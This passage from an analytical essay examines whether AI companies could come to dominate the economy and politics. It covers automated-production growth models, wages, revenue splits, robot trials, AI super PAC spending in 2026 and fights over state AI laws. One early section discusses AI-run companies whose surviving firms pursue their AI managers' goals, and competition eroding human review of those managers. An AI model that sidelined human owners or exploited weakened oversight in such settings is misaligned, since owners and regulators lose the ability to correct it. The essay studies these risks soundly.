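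They also leave chips and cloud computing out of the analysis, and acknowledge that a company with a monopoly in either could take the gains instead. The competition may also be politically fragile, because two of the three free-model developers they name, DeepSeek and Qwen, are Chinese. If the US government banned Chinese models on security grounds, American companies would lose some of the rivals that hold their prices down. European buyers might keep access to those models, which would help them bargain, but they would have no more say over a Chinese supplier than over an American one.

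The more serious objection is that competition can rush people into handing over decisions. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* quotes Amazon's chief executive warning that companies must build AI into their services to stay competitive. It also argues that where companies profit from surveillance and manipulation, more competition produces more of both.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that people would own but AI systems would run. The purpose is accountability, since every action could be traced to a human owner and a court could seize the company's assets. But they also expect that competition would cause badly organised companies to run out of money and computing power, and that the survivors would pursue consistent goals, generally those of their AI managers. They note that AI agents already make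 countless decisions that no human reviews, and that this is "the entire point of delegation".

As Christiano argued against Critch, people need not lose out, because owners could still write the managers' instructions and collect the profits. But the case against monopoly gives owners no reason to check the managers more carefully, and thin margins give them a strong reason to check less. A company with a 1% margin would make a loss if it spent 2% of its revenue on human review while its rivals spent nothing. Fierce competition would make it harder for any one executive to dominate a country, but it would also mean that no company could afford careful supervision unless the law required its rivals to pay for it too.

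## Would automated production make AI companies dominant in the economy?

In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, four AI companies earn thin margins in a world economy that grows by 10% a year. If automated factories made the economy grow several times faster, even thin margins could produce enormous profits. But an industry can produce far more without earning far more, and the companies that develop AI models would have to share the gains with chip makers, cloud companies and their own customers.

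### Factories that build factories

*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages through which automated production could grow. In the first, AI systems direct human workers and make them more productive. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, machines far smaller than today's might copy themselves even faster.

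Factories that copy themselves grow exponentially, at a rate set by how long they take to double in number:

growth rate = ln 2 ÷ doubling time

Factories that double every year have a continuous growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69 a year. If they double every two years, the rate is about 0.35, and output rises 41% each year. An economy growing at 2% a year, roughly the US rate, takes about 35 years to double.

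Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated the doubling time from American government statistics. Input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Other tables record the machines and buildings that each industry owns. Binder assumed that robots and computer chips replaced all the workers, and calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. With the production methods of 2017, it could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

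Today's economy grows much more slowly than an automated one could because a new machine is of little use without somebody to run it. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Reinvesting more would make sense if factories could also produce the workers. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, which is about six weeks if it works around the clock or six months at 40 hours a week.

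*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from a more detailed series, estimates a maximum growth rate of between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The estimate is this high partly because it assumes that producers use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and, for each product, the cheapest method American industry has used since 1947. The maximum applies only once AI can do all the work people now do in production, and only if owners consume almost nothing.

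Starting from today's economy would take longer, since it has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Investors bid up the price of machinery and construction, so physical goods become more expensive at first, and factories may hire more people while the boom lasts. Despite the higher prices, the people who would later lose those factory jobs might not see the boom as a threat.

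Energy is a more serious limit than minerals. Mining is only about 1% of output, so the economy could afford much more expensive ore, but cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants need more investment. The doubling time may be longer, since one reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objected that four hours of battery storage is far too little to make solar power reliable.

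Factories and solar panels also need land and permission to build on it. Like Critch, Binder expects places that restrict automation to lose out to places that don't. This seems right for outright bans, but governments also slow construction in many less deliberate ways. The Midwestern power line that OpenAI complained about took 13 years to complete, long enough for the fastest-growing economy Binder describes to double 13 times.

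### The jobs that machines can't do

Many economists expect much slower growth because the slowest tasks limit production. A restaurant with an infinitely fast cook can still serve only as many meals as the waiters can carry. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these limiting tasks "weak links". How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of some tasks.

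Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction *s* of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. It rises by half if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75, so the result depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure.

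The calculation also assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of nearly 50% even with σ at 0.3. Binder similarly argues that if people still have to do one factory task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can help with it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This argument is convincing for jobs people can learn in a few months, but retraining a redundant clerk as an electrician takes longer, and the boom would need electricians early.

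Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, allowing automation to speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, average income in 2060 is just 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can do that, but the result shows how fast growth accelerates once no essential task needs people. The results are preliminary, and they rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic" measurement, in which they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks industry had automated in each period.

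Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about growth to these weak links. But Binder also counts physical output, such as steel, machines and electricity, while Jones and Tonetti count gross domestic product (GDP), which values each thing at its price. A country might double its production of drones every year while its GDP grew slowly, because drones became almost free and people spent their money on nurses and builders. Physical output affects how much an army relies on automated factories. However, a company needs money for lobbying and campaign spending, and producing more does not always earn it more.

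### Wages could rise before they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as AI approaches the ability to do everything people can. Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity. They suggest measuring complexity by the computing power a machine needs for each task. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

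At first, automation makes workers more valuable. An architect whose software draws the plans can design more buildings, and architects are still scarce. But once machines can do enough of the tasks, labour is no longer scarce, and an extra worker adds no more than an extra machine. If a machine that can do the job rents for $5 an hour, no employer needs to pay a person more. Labour can stop being scarce even while machines still can't do some tasks, because the people who lose other work all compete to do those tasks.

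Wages therefore depend on a race. Each advance in automation takes work away from people, but building more machines makes the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate four outcomes:

| Scenario | Output | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Grows at about the pace of the past century | Rise indefinitely |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Grows much faster | Rise, then collapse |
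| Machines can do everything within five years | Grows about ten times faster than in the first scenario | Collapse much sooner |
| AI quickly automates many jobs, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | Keeps growing | Collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that wages in the 20-year scenario start to fall before full automation. Workers might therefore have the most bargaining power while their pay is still rising and they see little reason to use it. Korinek and Suh also find that a society could keep wages up by reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, or by slowing automation. Slowing automation would mean giving up a growing fraction of the output the country could have had. A shortage of something nobody can manufacture, such as certain minerals, would make growth stall and wages collapse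 at the same time.

The labour share of national income can fall even while wages rise. That share depends on another elasticity of substitution, between labour and capital (machines, buildings and other things people use in production). If workers become 1% more expensive relative to capital, companies use about 2% more capital per worker when the elasticity is 2, but only about 0.5% more when it is 0.5.

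Suppose capital owners get 40% of income and workers get 60%, and the amount of capital per worker then doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners' share falls to 25%, because there are too few workers to make good use of the new machines and the return on each machine drops sharply. With an elasticity of 2, the machines stay useful without extra workers, and the owners' share rises to about 49%. With an elasticity of 1, the split doesn't change.

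Most evidence about the past points to a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates that found this result very robust for the United States, and Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that most estimates are well below 1. This explains why the owners of capital have not taken an ever larger share of income in richer countries. Trammell expects AI to end this pattern. He argues that once robots and computers can do without people, extra machines will keep their value and almost all income will go to the machines' owners.

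The first estimates for AI show little sign of this change. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 between AI hardware and the combination of skilled workers and their equipment, which makes AI a mild complement to skilled work rather than a replacement for it. But the study's figures for AI hardware run only to 2024, when it was a small part of the country's capital, so the estimate is weak evidence about AI that can do a whole job.

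In Jones and Tonetti's model, the owners of machines can also lose out. If some essential tasks always need people, machine-made goods become so cheap that nearly all income eventually goes to the people who do those tasks, and capital's share of income falls towards zero. If machines can do everything, capital's share rises to 100%. In the slower of their two simulations, growth looks almost the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so a government could not tell from GDP which outcome the country was heading for.

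### More output, less revenue

Take an AI sector that makes up 2% of the economy. Its output grows by 30% a year, its prices stay the same, and the rest of the economy grows by 3%. The ratio between the two starts at 2 to 98 and rises by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.26, each year. It has to grow 49-fold for the sector to reach half the economy, so the time required is

ln 49 ÷ ln (1.30 ÷ 1.03) ≈ 17 years

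This kind of arithmetic makes it look as if any fast-growing industry must soon dominate. It fails if the industry's prices fall, because a sector's share of the economy depends on what customers pay. The table keeps output growth at 30% and changes only the prices:

| Yearly change in prices | Yearly change in revenue | Time to reach half the economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +30% | About 17 years |
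| −10% | +17% | About 31 years |
| −20% | +4% | About 400 years |
| −25% | −2.5% | Never |

AI prices are falling much faster than any of these. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tracked the cheapest model available at each level of ability and found that the price of a given amount of text fell by about 97% a year. Because newer models write longer answers, they estimate that the price of useful output fell by 94% a year, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much as it did a year earlier.

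AI revenue has still grown, because use has grown faster than prices have fallen. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the American AI sector's contribution to the economy rose sixfold, from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025. Quality-adjusted output rose more than 700-fold. The true gain to customers was surely smaller, because the adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and a law firm whose AI gets 16 times cheaper doesn't win 16 times as many cases.

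The $251 billion is less than 1% of the American economy, about the size of the country's passenger airlines. If it kept growing at 145% a year and everything else grew at 5%, it would make up more than half of the economy in about six years. Spending on data centres and power would soon run into the limits that slow Binder's boom, so this is not a forecast. But the growth so far shows that falling prices alone have not yet stopped the sector from expanding quickly.

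The history of computer chips is evidence against AI companies becoming dominant. For decades, chip makers produced vastly more computing power each year, but prices fell so quickly that their share of the economy stayed modest. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could avoid this pattern. Better chips made workers more productive, but customers still needed the workers, which limited how much they would pay for chips. Customers who can replace a worker with AI will compare its price with the worker's wage as well as with the price of earlier AI, so they may be willing to pay much more.

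Competition between developers could keep the price of an AI system close to the cost of running it, even if customers would be willing to pay more. AI companies would keep a large part of the wages their systems replace only if few rivals could do the same work, or if computing power became so scarce that they all had to charge more.

### Factories and jobs in late 2026

Factory robots can now do some jobs that used to need human hands and eyes, but they are not close to reproducing themselves. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its most capable model for controlling robots (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Humanoid robots running the model worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to a Chinese news site (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). They took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the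 line needed them. One AI model kept track of the whole job while another moved the robot's arms and hands.

The robots succeeded 96% of the time. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts they made, how long the trial lasted or whether they kept up with the line. A 4% failure rate matters on a production line because, if each bracket had a 96% chance of being placed correctly, a container of ten would be completely correct only about two times in three.

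Results on more than 200 other tasks were uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, gives examples. The robots closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, a task the earlier model had always failed. They took a hanging mug down and put it on a table 75% of the time, up from 29%, but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time. Such progress can make a robot useful quickly, since a factory needs it to do only a few jobs well. Binder's scenario is further off, because it also requires machines to repair, install and build other machines.

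General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can also help run robots. Anthropic found that they mostly failed when moving a robot's joints directly. They did much better when giving instructions to a controller already trained to handle movement, and performance was improving fast with newer models. If this continues, a developer of language models could enter robotics without first building robots.

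Robot hardware is already fairly cheap. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly targeting $20,000 for a full-size one.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite a 2025 study in which employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. They also cite a study in which companies that adopted AI tended to employ more people, even in jobs that AI seemed likely to replace. These findings can both be true, because a company that adopts AI may win business from its competitors and need more experienced staff, while employers as a whole hire fewer beginners. In a Wall Street Journal survey reported in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, leading economists split almost evenly on whether AI was already reducing employment.

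American workers' share of income has fallen, but mostly too early for AI to be the cause. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, labour's share fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of 2022. The decline gives some support to the gradual scenario, because it shows that workers can lose nine percentage points of business income over two decades without a political revolt over it.

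### Developers, chip makers, cloud companies and customers

Automation will make AI companies politically dominant only if the money it generates reaches people who will use it to protect AI from restraint. The Mercedes trial involved at least three businesses. Google supplied the AI, an American company called Apptronik made the robot, and Mercedes-Benz owned the factory. If the robots save money, all three will want a share, and the trial gives no reason to expect Google to get most of it.

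Sales of AI software pass through a longer chain. A customer pays a developer, the developer rents computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys chips. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for the United States in 2025 make it possible to see roughly how the money divides:

| Item | Estimate for 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Computing power used to serve customers | $110 billion |
| What AI services were worth | $164 billion |
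| Margin on those services | $55 billion |
| Staff who built and ran the services | $11 billion |
| Left for developers | $44 billion |
| Computing power used to develop new models | $110 billion |

Developers as a group earned $44 billion from serving customers and spent $110 billion on computing power for new models. They needed about $66 billion more from investors or from a parent company with other profits. The owners of the computing power received about $219 billion and had to pay for chips, buildings and electricity from it.

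These figures are rough. Korinek and McKelvey had no good data on how developers divide their computing power, so they assumed half went to customers and half to research. They estimated the value of AI services as the cost of the computing power plus 50%, and they included services that companies give away. Developers' actual receipts could therefore be much lower than the estimate, which would strengthen the conclusion that owning the machines has so far been a better business than developing the models.

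Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns while it is scarce but eventually, perhaps after a long time, to earn no more than other capital. If chips became plentiful, the advantage could pass to developers with models nobody else had, or to customers. Google is in an unusually strong position because it designs chips, rents out computing power and develops models, so it can profit from whichever of these is scarce. A company like that fits the scenario of economic dominance better than one that only develops models and must keep raising money to do so.

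Customers could easily end up with the largest share of the gains. In the invented example of Brackwater, the clerks' employers gained more than three times Brackwater's profit. But those employers might be thousands of insurers, hospitals and shops, each with many political concerns, and few would spend heavily to defend the AI industry. They might still oppose a law requiring them to go back to human clerks, because by then they would have no clerks and their prices would depend on the savings.

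The companies further up the chain don't always want the same things either. A chip maker gains from selling to as many countries and developers as possible, while a leading developer gains if rivals can't get chips. The November 2026 rule that cut off Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia chips hurt chip makers and helped leading developers. They agree more on faster approval for power lines and data centres, which benefits everyone in the chain. Wealth is less dangerous spread across several industries with different interests than concentrated in one company, but these industries still share an interest in building quickly.

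AI companies are owned by their shareholders, and Trammell reports that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, even indirectly. Private companies, which ordinary savers can rarely invest in, hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. He calculates that if all income went to capital and everybody's wealth earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income in the United States would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The coefficient runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 if one person receives everything, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa. He expects the real figure to be higher than 0.75 because the assets that ordinary families own, mostly houses, are unlikely to do as well as shares.

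The answer could be different outside the United States. Chinese companies such as Unitree could earn a large part of the income from robots, and the Communist Party would have far more say over how they used it than an American government would have over American companies. Mercedes-Benz might keep most of the savings from its robots in Germany while paying American companies for the AI and the hardware. Poorer countries could do worst. They have been catching up with rich ones by giving modern equipment to underemployed workers, and Trammell expects this catch-up to stop once machines no longer need workers. Each country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital it already owned.

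Automated production is more likely to enrich the owners of capital in general than to make a few AI developers dominant. The developers would dominate the economy only if they kept a clear technical lead or also owned the chips and factories. But they don't need to dominate it to have political influence. A developer that spends more than it earns depends on investors' confidence, which a single strict law could damage. It therefore has a strong motive to seek political help years before automated production could make it wealthy.

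## How far do lobbying and election spending shape AI policy?

Brackwater, the fictional company in the account of institutional drift, spent $40 million on politics and got the federal law it wanted. Real companies face opponents, courts and voters, and some spend far more than that without getting what they want. Estimates of money's influence also depend on what researchers measure: whether a law passes, whose opinions it matches, who gets a meeting, or what a company earns from the result.

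### What political scientists have measured

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues took a random sample of 98 issues on which groups had lobbied the US federal government, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for up to four years. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the variation in outcomes, partly because wealthy groups often fought on both sides.

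Existing policy had a large advantage. Opponents can stop a bill in committee, in either chamber or at the president's desk, and need to succeed only once. A bill with a 70% chance of surviving each of five stages has only a 17% chance of surviving them all. This helps AI companies that want no federal safety law and hinders those that want Congress to override state laws. The study can't show how much earlier lobbying went into existing policies.

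In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined whose opinions policy follows, using 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed policies. For each proposal, they estimated the views of people on low, middle and high incomes, recorded the positions of 43 interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. The government adopted about 18% of proposals that one in five affluent Americans supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the opinions of people on middle incomes made almost no difference.

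This is weaker evidence of oligarchy than many readers took it to be. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir pointed out that the original model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. The "affluent" people in the study were also at the 90th percentile of income, far below billionaires. These objections apply less to the finding about interest groups, which matters more for AI companies.

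In a field experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. Everyone who wanted to attend had donated to campaigns, but the organisation revealed this only to some offices, chosen at random. It told the others that the attendees were local constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. Because the assignment was random, knowing about the donations must have caused the difference. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

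In a 2016 study, the economist Karam Kang estimated the return on the energy industry's lobbying over all federal energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Spending had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, yet the average return was over 130%. A small effect can produce a high return because laws are worth so much to the companies they affect. If a rule is worth $500 million to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by half a percentage point, the expected gain is $2.5 million. Kang's estimate depends on a model of how companies decide what to spend, so it is less secure than the experiment on access.

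Kang's result explains why companies keep spending money on lobbying even though Baumgartner's team found that money rarely decides an issue. A voter might hardly notice a change of half a percentage point in one bill's chance of passing, but a company that gets that change on hundreds of bills, year after year, can gain a lot.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Until recently, AI developers spent little on lobbying. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on much besides AI, reported $24.4 million. Election spending soon far exceeded these sums. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026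 midterms.

Most of the money went to two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The networks disagree about regulation, and AI companies or their leaders fund both:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
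| Main known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($125 million in total) | Anthropic ($40 million to an affiliated non-profit) and its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

The donations to Leading the Future come from OpenAI's president and investors, and the filings do not name OpenAI itself as a donor. Anthropic gave directly to a non-profit, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections.

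Both networks copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy. In 2024 the industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars against candidates who favoured strict rules and supported friendly candidates in both parties. It did this partly to frighten legislators who had not yet taken a position, since a super PAC with a large balance can influence a senator without spending anything in the senator's state.

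The biggest test came in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports higher spending on the race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First supporting him.

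Bores came second even though his side spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, so spending alone did not decide the race. Leading the Future still gained little in Congress, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If it gained anything, it was by showing other state legislators that sponsoring an AI law could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, though they may also have noticed that it could bring $15 million of support.

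### What happened in November

After the New York primary, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to reporting that Stan cites.

Supporting a candidate who is certain to win cannot change the result, but it can buy or reward loyalty, and it raises a super PAC's success rate. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political money, shows how much such races raised the success rate of the super PAC Fairshake. Fairshake advertised a rate of about 92%, but its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to races it lost.

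The midterms went badly for the technology industry's candidates, and Democrats took both chambers of Congress. Gil (2026), in *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*, reports that AI and crypto super PACs spent $112 million on the general election, $74.7 million of it on the losing side. These totals are weak evidence about AI money, because most of the losses came from the $64 million that crypto groups spent in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, out of the Senate.

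The AI groups' own defeats were smaller. Among competitive general-election races, they spent the most on that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of their spending on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million, and she lost. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), a conservative AI group also spent about $2 million on Senate races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and its candidates lost all four. Public First helped to defeat a Republican congressman in Colorado, but in Alabama it had spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of a Republican who went on to lose.

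Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records strongly in favour of AI. This is weak evidence that voters punished them for supporting AI, because Newsweek's own ratings show that Republicans support data centres far more than Democrats do. In a year when voters turned against Republicans, most of the defeated incumbents would have been AI supporters even if AI had not influenced anyone's vote. A fairer test would compare them with Republicans in similar districts who were less supportive of AI.

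The money didn't follow party lines either. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, of which $50.2 million benefited Democrats and $28.8 million Republicans. The New York primary accounts for much of the Democratic total.

### What voters could not see

Leading the Future has to name its donors. However, it gave $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission, which bought the advertisements, so most voters saw those names instead. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), by the investigative news organisation Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat for fighting back against MAGA, Donald Trump's movement, while in Texas, American Mission praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The same donors paid for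 both advertisements, and neither mentioned AI. The Public First network also ran advertisements for and against Trump, depending on the audience.

The main gap in Public First's disclosures is its list of donors. Its non-profit, Public First Action, is a "social welfare" organisation, and American law does not require it to name its funders. Anthropic announced its own donations voluntarily. By Koltai's figures, Public First Action gave $24.3 million to Public First's three super PACs. If Anthropic's condition covers all the company's gifts, that money came from other donors, and the law does not entitle the public to know who they are.

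All of this appears to be legal. Campaign Legal Center wants tighter disclosure rules, better enforcement of the ban on coordination with candidates, and ultimately an end to unlimited election spending. Disclosure alone might not help much, because a voter who traced an advertisement to Brockman or Anthropic would still have to guess what the donor expected in return.

### The fight to override state AI laws

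Preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws, is the clearest test of what AI companies' political spending achieves, because the industry has asked for it so consistently. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a single national framework as the companies' central demand. They argue that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China.

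Supporters of blocking state AI laws first came close in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing them. Senators tried to save the ban by shortening it and tying it to federal broadband money. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The super PAC Leading the Future launched the following month, partly in response to this defeat, so it could not have helped the ban reach the Senate.

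Supporters tried again in December but failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the later steps. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would already be invalid because they conflict with federal rules. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law.

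In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before a judge had decided either case, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on telling people when such systems are in use. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many important requirements for safety and testing. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it and legislators had already postponed it once.

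In Congress, the demand has shrunk with each attempt. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although it would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

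Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. On 19 November Trahan proposed narrowing preemption further with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Companies that wanted to escape strict state laws would gain almost nothing from that version.

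By the end of November 2026, after almost a year and a half of attempts, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The House that takes up the question in January will have a Democratic majority. Baumgartner's team would have expected this result, since the companies were trying to change existing policy against organised opposition, including from part of their own industry.

### Laws that passed anyway

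California's AI bills show how an industry can lose a vote in the legislature and still shape the law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic risks and made those developers liable for some harms. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it contains no comparable rule on liability.

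New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million. She signed it in December, days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Opponents failed to stop California or New York from regulating, but both laws ended up milder than their sponsors had first proposed. Some of that is ordinary compromise, and nobody can say how much was due to lobbying.

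State elections are a natural place for AI companies to spend more because the races are cheap. A sum of $1 million would make little difference in a Senate campaign but could outspend every candidate for a seat in a state legislature. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reports that the AI groups had begun funding state candidates by August 2026.

Europe has no super PACs, and companies there rely much more on access to officials. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Two developers of such models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for lighter rules. But the final Act imposed duties on all general-purpose models and extra ones on the most powerful. In July 2025 dozens of European companies,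 including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission publicly refused, but that November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months.

The companies appear to have got through persistence much of what they failed to get in the original vote. The technical standards that businesses needed to comply with the law were also late, which gave a practical reason for delay. Even so, this case counts against the assumption that Europe's stricter law puts it beyond the industry's influence. After a law passes, it still has to come into force, and few voters follow that stage.

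### Blocking rules and writing them

Regulatory capture can mean that companies block rules, as the campaign for preemption tried to do, or that they help write rules that favor them over their competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) focuses on the second danger. It draws on the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit, and on Mancur Olson's explanation of why the public lets this happen. If a rule costs each of 100 million people $5 and gives one company $500 million, the company will hire lawyers to influence the rule, while each person has too little at stake to read it.

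Compliance costs can also protect large companies. A $2 million audit is 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $10 million. Dickinson fears that laws written specifically for AI will entrench the big technology companies in this way. He would rather leave most problems to general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts.

This remedy suits some problems much better than gradual loss of control. Someone defamed by a chatbot can sue its developer, but an agency's slow loss of the ability to question its AI system gives nobody grounds to sue. A company that wanted to block rules would also recommend legislating less, as Dickinson does, so the risk of capture doesn't settle whether to regulate. It helps to ask who would pay for a particular rule.

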